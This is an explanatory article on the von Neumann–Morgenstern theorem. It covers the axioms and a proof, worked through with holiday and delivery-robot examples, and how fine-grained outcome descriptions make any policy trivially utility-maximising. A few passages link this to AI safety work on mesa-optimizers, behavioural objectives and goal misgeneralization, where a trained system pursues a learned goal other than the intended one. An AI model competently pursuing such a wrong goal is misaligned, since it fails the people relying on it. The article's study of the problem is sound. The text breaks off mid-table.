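# Behavioural objectives and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: inferring utility functions from choices between lotteries

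## What preferences, lotteries and behavioural objectives are

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's choices between gambles meet four conditions, we can give each possible result a number so that the agent always takes the gamble with the higher average number. This assignment of numbers is called a utility function. Economists used the theorem as the basis for much of their work on risk. AI safety researchers also use it to give a precise meaning to the phrase "what this system appears to be after".

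An observer who cannot see inside an agent, or cannot make sense of what is there, can still offer it options and record which one it takes. From this record, the observer wants to find a single function that summarises the agent's past choices and predicts new ones. Prediction is harder than summary, since a copy of the record would already summarise it. The function becomes useful when the agent's choices between a few simple gambles are enough to work out what it will do with complicated ones.

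### The basic terms

An *agent* here is anything that can face a choice and respond to it, such as a person, a firm or a language model. An *outcome* is a possible result that the agent has preferences about, and the analyst decides how much detail to describe it in. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes, each with a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example {$100, 0.5; $300, 0.3; $200, 0.2}, which has a 50% chance of paying $100, a 30% chance of paying $300 and a 20% chance of paying $200. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with a probability of one on that outcome.

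The agent knows these probabilities because they are part of the offer. Decision theorists call this choice under risk. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit, by contrast, has to judge for herself how likely bad weather is. If she turns back, an onlooker cannot tell whether she thought a storm was likely or just minded storms a great deal. When the probabilities are stated and the agent takes them at face value, the observer only has to work out how much the agent values each outcome.

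An agent's *preference relation* specifies, for every pair of lotteries A and B, whether the agent would choose A over B (written A ≻ B), choose B over A (B ≻ A), or be indifferent between them (A ∼ B). It includes infinitely many pairs that nobody will ever offer the agent, so any list of actual choices is only a sample from the relation.

Scholars disagree about what a preference is. On one view, popular among economists and known as revealed preference, it is only a disposition to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take it to be a judgement that one option is better than another, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. The difference matters when an agent has no settled opinion. Someone forced to choose between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty will pick one, which is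 enough for a preference on the first view, though they may have none on the second. The mathematics of the theorem is the same on both views, but an observer who has only choices to go on has to adopt the first. The resulting utility function then gives no information about any judgement behind the choices without a further argument.

Last comes *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If lottery L gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and u is the utility function, then

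EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A *VNM utility* is a function u for which this average ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose an agent ranks three holidays, with Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam (the cities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Any three numbers in the right order represent this ranking, and a function that records only the order is an *ordinal* utility function. It predicts every choice the agent makes between holidays it is sure to get. Now suppose the agent must choose between Bangkok for certain and a fair coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 0.9 and 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the agent takes Bangkok. If they are 0, 0.2 and 1, it takes the coin toss. Both sets of numbers fit the ranking, so the ranking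 alone doesn't determine which option the agent takes.

Lotteries let us measure where Bangkok falls between Amsterdam and Cardiff in an agent's preferences. We offer the agent a choice between Bangkok and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent. Suppose this happens at a chance of 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and that of Cardiff to 1, the utility of Bangkok must equal the expected utility of the lottery, which is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75.

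With that one extra number, the observer can predict choices they have never offered. Let M be an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and N a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. The table gives the expected utility of each lottery on three scales that all rank the cities in the same order.

| Utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | M | N | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
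| 0, 0.75, 1 | 0.375 | 0.4 | N |
| 1, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | N |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.45 | 0.4 | M |

Multiplying every utility on the first scale by 4 and adding 1 gives the second scale. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant is called a *positive affine transformation*. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one, the expected utility of every lottery changes in the same way, from EU(L) to 4EU(L) + 1, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. The third scale keeps the order of the cities but changes Bangkok's position relative to the other two, which reverses the predicted choice. The observer can discard this scale because it is also inconsistent with the agent's indifference at 3/4.

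A utility function that is fixed except for such transformations is *cardinal*, or more exactly has an interval scale. *Preference*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, compares this kind of scale with temperature. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it is meaningless to call the second temperature double the first. Ratios between *differences*, however, are the same on either scale. In the example, the difference in utility between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff on both of the scales that fit. This ratio describes the odds the agent will accept, not how good Cardiff is in any absolute sense. It doesn't allow comparison between agents either, because two people could agree on every lottery over these cities while one would love Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

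### From Bernoulli to 1947

The idea of averaging utilities is much older than the theorem, but for two centuries people used it to work out the value of gambles from assumed utilities, rather than to infer utilities from choices. Early writers on probability priced a gamble at its average payout. Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that Christiaan Huygens imagined a player who hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and held that the right to pick a hand is worth five. This rule failed for a game that Gabriel Cramer described in 1728, simplifying one by Nicolaus Bernoulli. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives one écu if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds half an écu to the average, which is therefore infinite, yet no sensible person would pay more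 than a modest sum to play. Cramer explained that people value money by the use they can make of it, and he tried the square root of the sum as a measure of that value.

Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the English translation of a Latin paper of 1738, describes a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, less than its average payout of 10,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the money is worth to each. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. By this formula, a man with 100 ducats should value the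 ticket at only about 1,300.

Bernoulli defended his utility curve as plausible but conceded exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs two thousand ducats more to buy his freedom. He assumed the curve and worked out from it which gambles a person should accept, rather than deriving it from anyone's choices.

By the early twentieth century, economists had grown uneasy about where utility numbers came from. Vilfredo Pareto and the other ordinalists held that choices are the only secure evidence about utility. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals an order, but we can't infer from it that tea has twice the utility of coffee, or a utility of 5. If utilities are only ordinal, maximising their average makes no sense, as the table above shows. Moscati reports that expected utility had few supporters left in economics by the early 1940s.

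In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern answered the ordinalists. They accepted that choices are the evidence, but included choices between lotteries as well as between sure things. This runs the expected utility rule "backwards", as the lecture notes put it, from choices to utilities. Frank Ramsey had sketched much the same idea in 1926, but few people noticed. According to the HET Website, a resource on the history of economic thought, von Neumann and Morgenstern's insight was to define preferences over lotteries alone and deduce preferences over outcomes from them. The first edition of their book stated the axioms, and an appendix to the second edition, in 1947, proved that the axioms suffice.

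Saying that an agent maximises expected utility is not circular, even though utility is defined as the thing whose average the agent maximises, because for many patterns of choice no such function exists. For example, if the agent that is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff also chooses M over N, no assignment of numbers to the three cities fits both answers and the ranking. A utility function exists exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy the theorem's four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence).

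The change of direction also changed the meaning of "utility". In Bernoulli's paper it is the benefit a person gets from money, while in the 1944 theory it is any set of numbers that reproduces the agent's choices. Moscati notes that it is still controversial whether those numbers also measure how strongly the agent desires anything.

### The behavioural objective

AI researchers encountered a similar gap between choices and what produces them. Engineers specify a score, and a training algorithm searches for neural network parameters that do well on it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when the resulting network is itself an optimizer, meaning a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They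 called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", and the objective it uses in its search the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever the training process happened to find that worked, rather than something engineers wrote down.

They distinguished this from the *behavioural objective*, the objective that a system appears to optimise, judging from its behaviour. A mesa-objective is part of a system's internal machinery, so a system that runs no search does not have one. Hubinger and colleagues grant that arguably any system has a behavioural objective, even a brick or a bottle cap. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm to do so; the optimizer is the person who designed it. One can still write down an objective that the cap maximises perfectly, worth 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. This objective fits all of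 the cap's behaviour but is useless. They think the behavioural objective of a real optimizer is more likely to be meaningful, because its outputs are selected to serve its mesa-objective.

They formally defined the behavioural objective as the objective recovered by "perfect" *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), rather than through the VNM theorem. IRL infers a reward function from the actions an agent takes in an environment. They took the notion from earlier work by Jan Leike and others, and did not specify what would make the inference perfect. They also acknowledged that behaviour does not, in general, determine a unique reward function, so it is unclear which one the perfect method should return.

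The theorem gives a notion of the same kind, an objective read off from behaviour, with these gaps filled. It comes with conditions under which the function exists, so a system can fail to have one. It settles how much freedom remains, namely the choice of zero and unit. And every number has a meaning in terms of choices, as Bangkok's 0.75 reports the odds at which the agent was indifferent. The bottle cap fares differently too. It makes no choices between lotteries, and the most generous reading, that it is indifferent among them all, yields a constant function and no spurious goal. (An analyst can bring the trivial objective back by writing the agent's own action into the description of each outcome, which is one reason those descriptions need care.)

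Posing the choices also gives the observer some control over the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its behaviour in training fits "reach doors" and "reach red things" equally well. If the agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new mazes, this is called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) connects it to the same ambiguity in IRL. An observer who can choose the questions does not have to wait for a new maze, and can offer the agent a choice between a blue door and a red object that is not a door.

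This exactness requires that someone can offer the agent lotteries and that the agent responds to the stated probabilities. A language model can read a description of a gamble and answer, but a maze-running agent usually can't. For such systems, IRL may be the only method available.

In practice, the analyst starts with the theorem's construction, because it determines which questions to ask. The analyst then lists the outcomes, decides how finely to describe them, poses the choices, and fits utilities to the answers, which in real agents vary from one trial to the next. The next step is to test the axioms on the same agent, since a fitting program will return numbers whether or not a VNM utility exists. Where lotteries are impossible, the analyst turns to actions and to IRL. The last step is to investigate whether anything inside the system corresponds to the fitted function, which requires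 a different kind of evidence.

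## How the theorem builds a utility function from choices

A delivery robot chooses between routes, each with stated probabilities of four outcomes: the robot arrives on time (A), arrives late (B), returns to the depot with the parcel undelivered (C), or is destroyed (D). It prefers A to B, B to C and C to D. An observer who can offer it any pair of routes wants to assign a number to each outcome so that the routes' probability-weighted averages predict every choice the robot makes. The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also gives a procedure for finding these numbers, which here needs only two measurements beyond the ranking.

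Both the axioms and the proof rely on mixing lotteries. If L and M are lotteries and α is a probability, the mixture αL + (1 − α)M gives each outcome α times its probability in L plus (1 − α) times its probability in M. It works like a two-stage gamble that picks L with probability α, or else M, and then runs the chosen lottery. For example, if L is an even chance of B or D and M is A for certain, a fair coin toss between L and M gives a 50% chance of A, a 25% chance of B and a 25% chance of D. The theorem treats this two-stage gamble as the same lottery as a single draw with those probabilities. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing to finding the centre of gravity of two weights. They wanted to assign numbers to preferences so that a mixture's number would be the weighted average of the numbers for L and M, just as a centre of gravity is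 the weighted average of the weights' positions.

### The four axioms

Write L ≿ M when the agent prefers L to M or is indifferent between them.

*Completeness* requires that the agent can rank any two lotteries L and M, so that L ≿ M, M ≿ L, or both if it is indifferent. This excludes a robot that has no ranking between B and an even gamble on A and D. Having no ranking differs from being indifferent. If the chance of A in the gamble rises from 0.5 to 0.51, a robot that was indifferent should now take the gamble, while a robot that had no ranking may still have none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were more doubtful about completeness than about mixing. They noted that a theory without completeness would give each lottery a vector of numbers instead of a single number.

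*Transitivity* requires that if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N. Let G be a lottery that gives A with 60% probability and D otherwise. The axiom excludes a robot that takes B over C, C over G, and G over B. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to satisfy u(B) > u(C) > EU(G) > u(B). Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives the usual argument against such cycles, the money pump. An agent that pays a little for each swap ends the cycle with what it had at the start, minus the payments.

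*Continuity* applies when L ≻ M ≻ N. It requires that there be probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

αL + (1 − α)N ≻ M and M ≻ βL + (1 − β)N.

In words, a mixture of the best and worst lotteries is better than the middle one if the chance of the worst is small enough, and worse than the middle one if the chance of the best is small enough. This excludes a robot that prefers A to B but will not accept any risk of D, however small, to get A instead of B. No finite utility for D reproduces that policy. For example, with u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.8 and u(D) = −1,000,000, the robot should still accept a risk of destruction below about one in five million. However, an observer who sees only a finite number of such refusals can't establish a violation, because some lower utility for D will fit them all.

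*Independence* requires that for any lotteries L, M and N, and any α greater than 0 and at most 1,

L ≿ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≿ αM + (1 − α)N.

Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. The condition holds in both directions, so it also applies with ≻ or ∼ in place of ≿. Suppose the robot chooses B over a gamble with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of D. Now add a 50% chance that the depot recalls the robot whichever route it has picked, which gives C. The choice of route matters only if there is no recall, and then the robot faces the same two options as before. A robot that switches to the gamble once recall is possible violates independence. Li describes this axiom as often the most controversial of the four, and experiments have found people who violate it.

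The weight α must be positive. If it could be 0, both mixtures would be N, and the axiom would require the agent to be indifferent among all lotteries.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), its absence caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud resolved the matter in 1952. The original axioms were about abstract "utilities" rather than lotteries, and two lotteries have the same utility if the agent is indifferent between them. Treating the mixture of two utilities as a single utility therefore assumes that equivalent lotteries are interchangeable inside a mixture, which is the part of independence that concerns indifference. Jacob Marschak and John Nash were the first to publish the condition explicitly, in 1950. The HET Website's four axioms come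 from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen.

### The theorem in both directions

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Any other function with this property is a positive affine transformation of u.

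It is easier to go from the function to the axioms. Suppose u exists. Any two real numbers stand in some order, and that order is transitive, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. For independence, note that the expected utility of a mixture is the same mixture of expected utilities:

EU(αL + (1 − α)N) = αEU(L) + (1 − α)EU(N).

When we compare the expected utilities of αL + (1 − α)N and αM + (1 − α)N, the term (1 − α)EU(N) cancels. Dividing by α, which is positive, leaves a comparison of EU(L) with EU(M). For continuity, let EU(L) > EU(M) > EU(N). The expected utility of αL + (1 − α)N approaches EU(L) as α rises towards 1, so it exceeds EU(M) for some α below 1. It approaches EU(N) as α falls towards 0, so it is less than EU(M) for some α above 0.

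The other direction is harder because none of the axioms mentions utilities or averages, so the proof has to construct utilities from preferences alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted each axiom to have an "immediate intuitive meaning", so that a reader could judge it without first accepting a theory of utility.

### From choices to numbers

Completeness and transitivity let the observer sort a finite set of outcomes from best to worst. If the best and worst outcomes tie, all outcomes tie, so by independence all lotteries are equivalent and a constant function represents the preferences. Otherwise, the observer picks a best outcome and a worst outcome, which for the robot are A and D, with A ≻ D. G(p) denotes the gamble that gives A with probability p and D with probability 1 − p, so G(1) is A for certain and G(0) is D for certain. The proof matches every lottery with one of these gambles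 and then compares the gambles by their chance of A.

For this to work, the agent must always prefer a higher chance of the best outcome, a property called *monotonicity*. G(0.8) and G(0.6) both give at least a 0.6 chance of A and at least a 0.2 chance of D. The remaining 0.2 of probability goes to A in G(0.8) and to D in G(0.6). Since the robot prefers A to D and the gambles are otherwise identical, independence implies that it prefers G(0.8). The same argument works for any p > q, with p − q as the probability on which the gambles differ.

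Next, continuity implies that the robot is indifferent between each outcome and some gamble G(p). Suppose we offer the robot a choice between B and G(p) for every value of p. At p = 0 it takes B, and at p = 1 it takes the gamble. By monotonicity and transitivity it switches only once as p rises, so there is a dividing point p\* such that B ≿ G(p) for every p below p\* and G(p) ≻ B for every p above it. This does not yet settle what the robot prefers at p\* itself.

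Suppose the robot strictly prefers B to G(p\*). Then A ≻ B ≻ G(p\*), and by continuity some mixture of A and G(p\*) is still worse than B. But this mixture has a chance of A greater than p\*, where the gamble is better than B, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that the robot strictly prefers G(p\*) to B. Then G(p\*) ≻ B ≻ D, and by continuity some mixture of G(p\*) and D is still better than B. But this mixture has a chance of A less than p\*, where B is at least as good as the gamble, which is also a contradiction. By completeness, B ∼ G(p\*). Monotonicity makes p\* unique, because the robot strictly prefers a gamble with a higher chance of A and so cannot be indifferent between B and two different gambles.

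The robot that refuses all risk of destruction shows why the proof needs continuity here. It prefers B to G(p) for every p below 1, but it prefers A to B, and G(1) is A. Its dividing point is therefore 1, and no value of p makes it indifferent between B and G(p).

Call the indifference probability of an outcome x p(x), and define u(x) = p(x). This is a definition, so it needs no axiom. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose our robot is indifferent between arriving late and a 0.8 chance of arriving on time, otherwise destruction, and between returning to the depot and a 0.5 chance of arriving on time, otherwise destruction. Then

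u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.8, u(C) = 0.5, u(D) = 0.

So far, the numbers describe only single outcomes. Independence extends them to lotteries, because it lets us replace an outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without making the lottery better or worse. For example, suppose a route has a 30% chance of A, 40% of B, 20% of C and 10% of D. The table shows how the probabilities change when we replace B with G(0.8) and then C with G(0.5).

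| Lottery | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original route | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After replacing B | 0.62 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| After replacing C | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

The first replacement turns the 0.40 chance of B into a 0.32 chance of A and a 0.08 chance of D. The second turns the 0.20 chance of C into a 0.10 chance of A and a 0.10 chance of D. The robot is indifferent between each lottery and the next by independence, and therefore between the original route and G(0.72) by transitivity. The route's expected utility is also 0.72, since 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72.

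The general case works in the same way. Let L give outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. After we replace every outcome by its equivalent gamble, only A and D remain. Each xᵢ contributes pᵢu(xᵢ) to the chance of A, so

L ∼ G(p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)) = G(EU(L)).

Every lottery is therefore equivalent to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes in which the chance of the best equals the lottery's expected utility. For two lotteries L and M, these gambles are G(EU(L)) and G(EU(M)). By monotonicity, the gamble with the higher chance of A ranks higher, and by transitivity, L and M rank in the same order as their gambles. So L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), which completes the proof.

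With these utilities, the robot should prefer C for certain to a 50/50 gamble between B and D, because C's utility of 0.5 is greater than the gamble's expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. It should be indifferent between B and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With n outcomes, the observer needs n − 2 indifference probabilities, and these determine the agent's preference between any two of the infinitely many lotteries.

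These predictions can be wrong. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) contains an exercise about Jennifer, who prefers more money to less. She is indifferent between $2,000 and a gamble that pays $3,000 with probability 5/6 and $500 otherwise. She is also indifferent between $1,000 and a gamble that pays $3,000 with probability 2/3 and $500 otherwise. If we set u($500) = 0 and u($3,000) = 1, then u($2,000) = 5/6 and u($1,000) = 2/3. An equal chance of all four sums therefore has an expected utility of 5/8, and an even chance of $2,000 or $1,000 has an expected utility of 3/4. Jennifer says she would choose the equal chance of all four. No single utility function fits all her answers, so her preferences violate at least one axiom, but we can't tell which one from these answers alone.

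### How far the choices fix the numbers

The choice of 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes was arbitrary. To see how much else could have been different, suppose another function v also has an expected value that ranks lotteries as the agent does. Since the agent prefers A to D, v(A) > v(D). Each outcome x is equivalent to the gamble G(u(x)), so its value under v must equal the expected value of v for that gamble:

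v(x) = u(x)v(A) + (1 − u(x))v(D) = [v(A) − v(D)]u(x) + v(D).

This is a positive affine transformation of u, with the positive multiplier v(A) − v(D) and the constant v(D). Once the observer has chosen numbers for two outcomes that are not equivalent, the agent's preferences determine the numbers for all other outcomes.

The argument works only for functions whose *expected value* represents the agent's preferences. Cubing the expected utility of every lottery keeps the lotteries in the same order, but the cubes are not an affine transformation of the original values. They are not the expected value of any function on the outcomes, so they do not count as a second VNM utility.

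For the robot, take the transformation 100u − 20.

| Outcome | u | 100u − 20 |
|---|---|---|
| On time (A) | 1 | 80 |
| Late (B) | 0.8 | 60 |
| Returned to depot (C) | 0.5 | 30 |
| Destroyed (D) | 0 | −20 |

The predictions are the same. C is worth 30, and the even gamble on B and D is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−20) = 20, so the robot still chooses C. The lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C is worth 48 + 12 = 60, the same as B. Ratios of differences also stay the same. The difference between A and B is two-thirds of the difference between B and C on both scales, 0.2 against 0.3 on one and 20 against 30 on the other.

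Other features of the numbers change. Destruction has a utility of zero on the original scale but a negative utility on the new one, where a gamble with a 20% chance of arriving on time has a utility of zero. The difference between A and B grows from 0.2 to 20, although the robot cares no more about punctuality than before. Ratios of utilities also change, as ratios of temperatures do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The utility of B is 1.6 times that of C on the original scale and twice that of C on the new one. We therefore can't learn anything about the agent from an outcome's negative utility unless we know what zero stands for.

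The ratio of differences also predicts that the robot should prefer B to an even gamble on A and C, since the loss from B to C (0.3) is larger than the gain from B to A (0.2). On any scale v, the indifference probability of x equals [v(x) − v(D)] / [v(A) − v(D)], the share of the distance from worst to best that x covers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed measuring utility by this ratio before they set out any axioms.

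This also gives a simple test of whether two fitted functions represent the same preferences. They do if they match after each is rescaled so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. In another exercise from the open-access *Game Theory* textbook, one function assigns 44, 170, −10, 26 and 98 to five outcomes, and another assigns 32, 95, 5, 23 and 59. After rescaling, both become 0.3, 1, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The second function is half the first plus 10, so they predict identical choices.

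### Larger sets of outcomes and machine-checked proofs

An observer may discover an outcome better than the best on the list, or worse than the worst. The proof on the HET Website then keeps the two original reference points, here u(A) = 1 and u(D) = 0, and extends the scale beyond them. Suppose the robot could also arrive early (E), which it prefers to A, and that it is indifferent between A for certain and a 0.8 chance of E, otherwise D. Then 1 = 0.8 × u(E), so u(E) = 1.25. Suppose also that the crash could injure a pedestrian (F), which is worse than D, and that the robot is indifferent between D for certain and a 0.9 chance of A, otherwise F. Then 0 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × u(F), so u(F) = −9. The utilities of A, B, C and D do not change, and the observer can keep extending the scale even if there is no best or worst outcome.

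In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor published a more general theorem. As Herstein and Milnor's abstract explains, it weakens the earlier axioms and allows infinitely many sure prospects. Arrival times are an example, if any number of minutes counts as a different outcome. Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, state the result compactly. In place of lotteries, it uses a *mixture set*, which is any set with a mixing operation that follows three rules:

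- A mixture that gives all the weight to one element is that element.
- The order in which we name the two elements makes no difference.
- Mixing a and b with weight μ on a, and then mixing the result with b again with weight λ on the result, is the same as mixing a and b once with weight λμ on a.

Lotteries follow these rules, but so does any convex set of vectors, meaning a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

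Herstein and Milnor assumed that preferences are complete and transitive. Their version of independence covers only even mixtures: if the agent is indifferent between x and z, then for any y it is indifferent between an even mixture of x and y and an even mixture of z and y. Their continuity axiom concerns the set of weights α at which αx + (1 − α)y ≿ z, and the set at which z ≿ αx + (1 − α)y. Both sets must be closed, which means that they include their own boundary points. This leads quickly to the indifference probability. If x ≻ z ≻ y, neither set is empty, and by completeness the two together cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. Two non-empty closed sets cannot cover an interval without overlapping, and at a weight in the overlap the agent is indifferent. From these assumptions they derived a function u, unique up to positive affine transformation, with

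u(αa + (1 − α)b) = αu(a) + (1 − α)u(b).

When each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes, this equation gives the expected utility formula directly, even if the full set of outcomes is infinite. A lottery can also spread its probability over a continuous range of arrival times. The formula is then an integral and, according to the HET Website, requires stronger conditions than the continuity axiom in Jensen's list.

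Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) give a computer-checked proof of the finite theorem in the current version of *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. They use Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step, and prove that the axioms are necessary and sufficient. The code, Parsert's *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, defines independence as above, with a weight greater than 0 and at most 1.

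A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check that the assumptions are the intended ones. Li's paper presents a formalisation in another proof checker, Lean, in which the continuity axiom is too strong. It applies when p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r, so p and q can be the same lottery. In that case, the axiom requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than p, but independence implies that p is strictly better than any such mixture. The two axioms are compatible only if the agent is indifferent among all lotteries, so the theorem as printed doesn't apply to any agent that prefers one lottery to another. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r, as in the axiom above, removes the problem.

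*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026), a later Lean project on lotteries, tests its theorems for undeclared axioms, which it distinguishes from assumptions stated in a theorem. Li's continuity axiom is a stated assumption, so such a test would not catch the error.

### What the numbers mean

The robot's utilities, like those in the holiday example, cannot be compared with another agent's. In an exercise from the *Game Theory* textbook, Rachel's utilities for a summer internship at the White House, a free week in Europe, $800 and a concert ticket are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the same as the robot's. This does not mean that getting the concert ticket is as bad for her as destruction is for the robot.

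Setting every agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 lets us compare utilities between agents only if we assume that the gap between best and worst is equally large for everyone. The numbers also depend on which outcomes are listed. If we add the crash that injures a pedestrian to the robot's original four outcomes and rescale, the utilities of A, B, C and D become 1, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.9. Destruction now seems nearly as good as arriving on time, even though the robot's preferences among the original lotteries haven't changed.

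Even for a single agent, the utilities need not measure how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. In 1975, Lloyd Shapley studied how to measure this strength directly, using judgements about whether one change of outcome is more desirable than another. Qin and Shubik point out that these judgements concern something different from choices between lotteries, so there is generally no reason for the scales built from them to agree. They also offer a proof that the scales agree when the judgements are about levels of VNM utility.

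That proof fails because it applies the uniqueness result to a function that only has to rank the outcomes correctly. Suppose an agent has the robot's utilities, but its judgements of strength follow their squares, which are 1, 0.64, 0.25 and 0. These judgements satisfy Shapley's conditions. The improvement from late to on time (0.36) is then more desirable than the improvement from destroyed to returned (0.25), even though the corresponding differences in VNM utility are 0.2 and 0.5. Qin and Shubik suspect that the link between the two scales will not hold empirically.

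The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything. One robot might store the numbers 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 and compute an average for every route. Another might do the same with 80, 60, 30 and −20. A third might follow a table of choices that an engineer filled in by hand. If all three make the same choices between lotteries, they have the same VNM utility. We obtained the numbers from the robot's preferences, so we can't explain its choice of C over the even gamble on B and D by saying it saw that 0.5 is greater than 0.4. To find out which kind of robot we have, we need evidence about its internal workings.

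Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether they had shown "too much", since people had long disputed whether a rational agent should care only about averages. They answered that they had "practically defined" utility as the quantity for which averaging is legitimate. This definition can account for caution about particular outcomes, but not for a taste for gambling itself.

Suppose an agent has the robot's utilities but adds a bonus of 0.05 to any lottery with an uncertain result. It values a lottery with a 99% chance of arriving on time and a 1% chance of destruction at 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04, but values arriving on time for certain at only 1. It therefore prefers a lower chance of its best outcome to a higher one. This violates monotonicity, which follows from independence, so no utility function on the four outcomes represents its preferences. To fit such an agent into the theory, an analyst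 has to describe the outcomes more finely, treating arriving on time after a gamble and arriving on time for certain as different outcomes.

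## Deciding what counts as an outcome

An agent that likes gambling for its own sake fits the theory only if the analyst describes its outcomes more finely. The finer description may well be right, since some agents do respond to risk itself. But the theorem does not limit how finely an analyst may describe outcomes, and with fine enough descriptions, any pattern of choices is consistent with the axioms.

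### A utility function for every policy

Consider a system that acts in steps. Before each step it has a history h, which is everything it has observed and done so far, and it then takes an action a. Its policy is the rule that gives its action after every possible history. Let the outcomes be complete histories, and score each step by

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes a after h, and 0 otherwise.

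Suppose we score each action in a history 1 if it is the action the policy would take and 0 otherwise, and let the utility of the complete history be the sum of these scores. Over T steps the policy scores T, the highest possible total, whatever the environment does. Any policy that departs from it scores less. A system that follows the policy therefore maximises expected utility, whatever the policy is. Rohin Shah presents this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) and notes that others had given it before. The construction also covers a policy that acts at random if we score 1 for every action the policy might take, although other policies may then do equally well.

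Suppose a robot arm twitches left, right, right. Of the eight possible sequences of three twitches, this one scores 3 under U and the others score at most 2, so the arm maximises U. But we had to know the arm's policy to write U down, and U contains no other information. Over twenty steps, there are more than a million histories in which the arm has to choose, and U needs a separate entry for each. An observer who has seen the arm act after only some of these histories can't fill in the remaining entries. U is as trivial as the bottle cap's objective, and a function like it can be written for any agent.

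### Paying to go in circles

Adding the time to each outcome has a similar effect. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) gives the example of an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities and the agent would rather keep its money, it prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley. These preferences violate transitivity, and the trip leaves the agent $150 poorer.

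Now let an outcome consist of a city and a time. The table gives one set of dollar values for being in each city after each step.

| City | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
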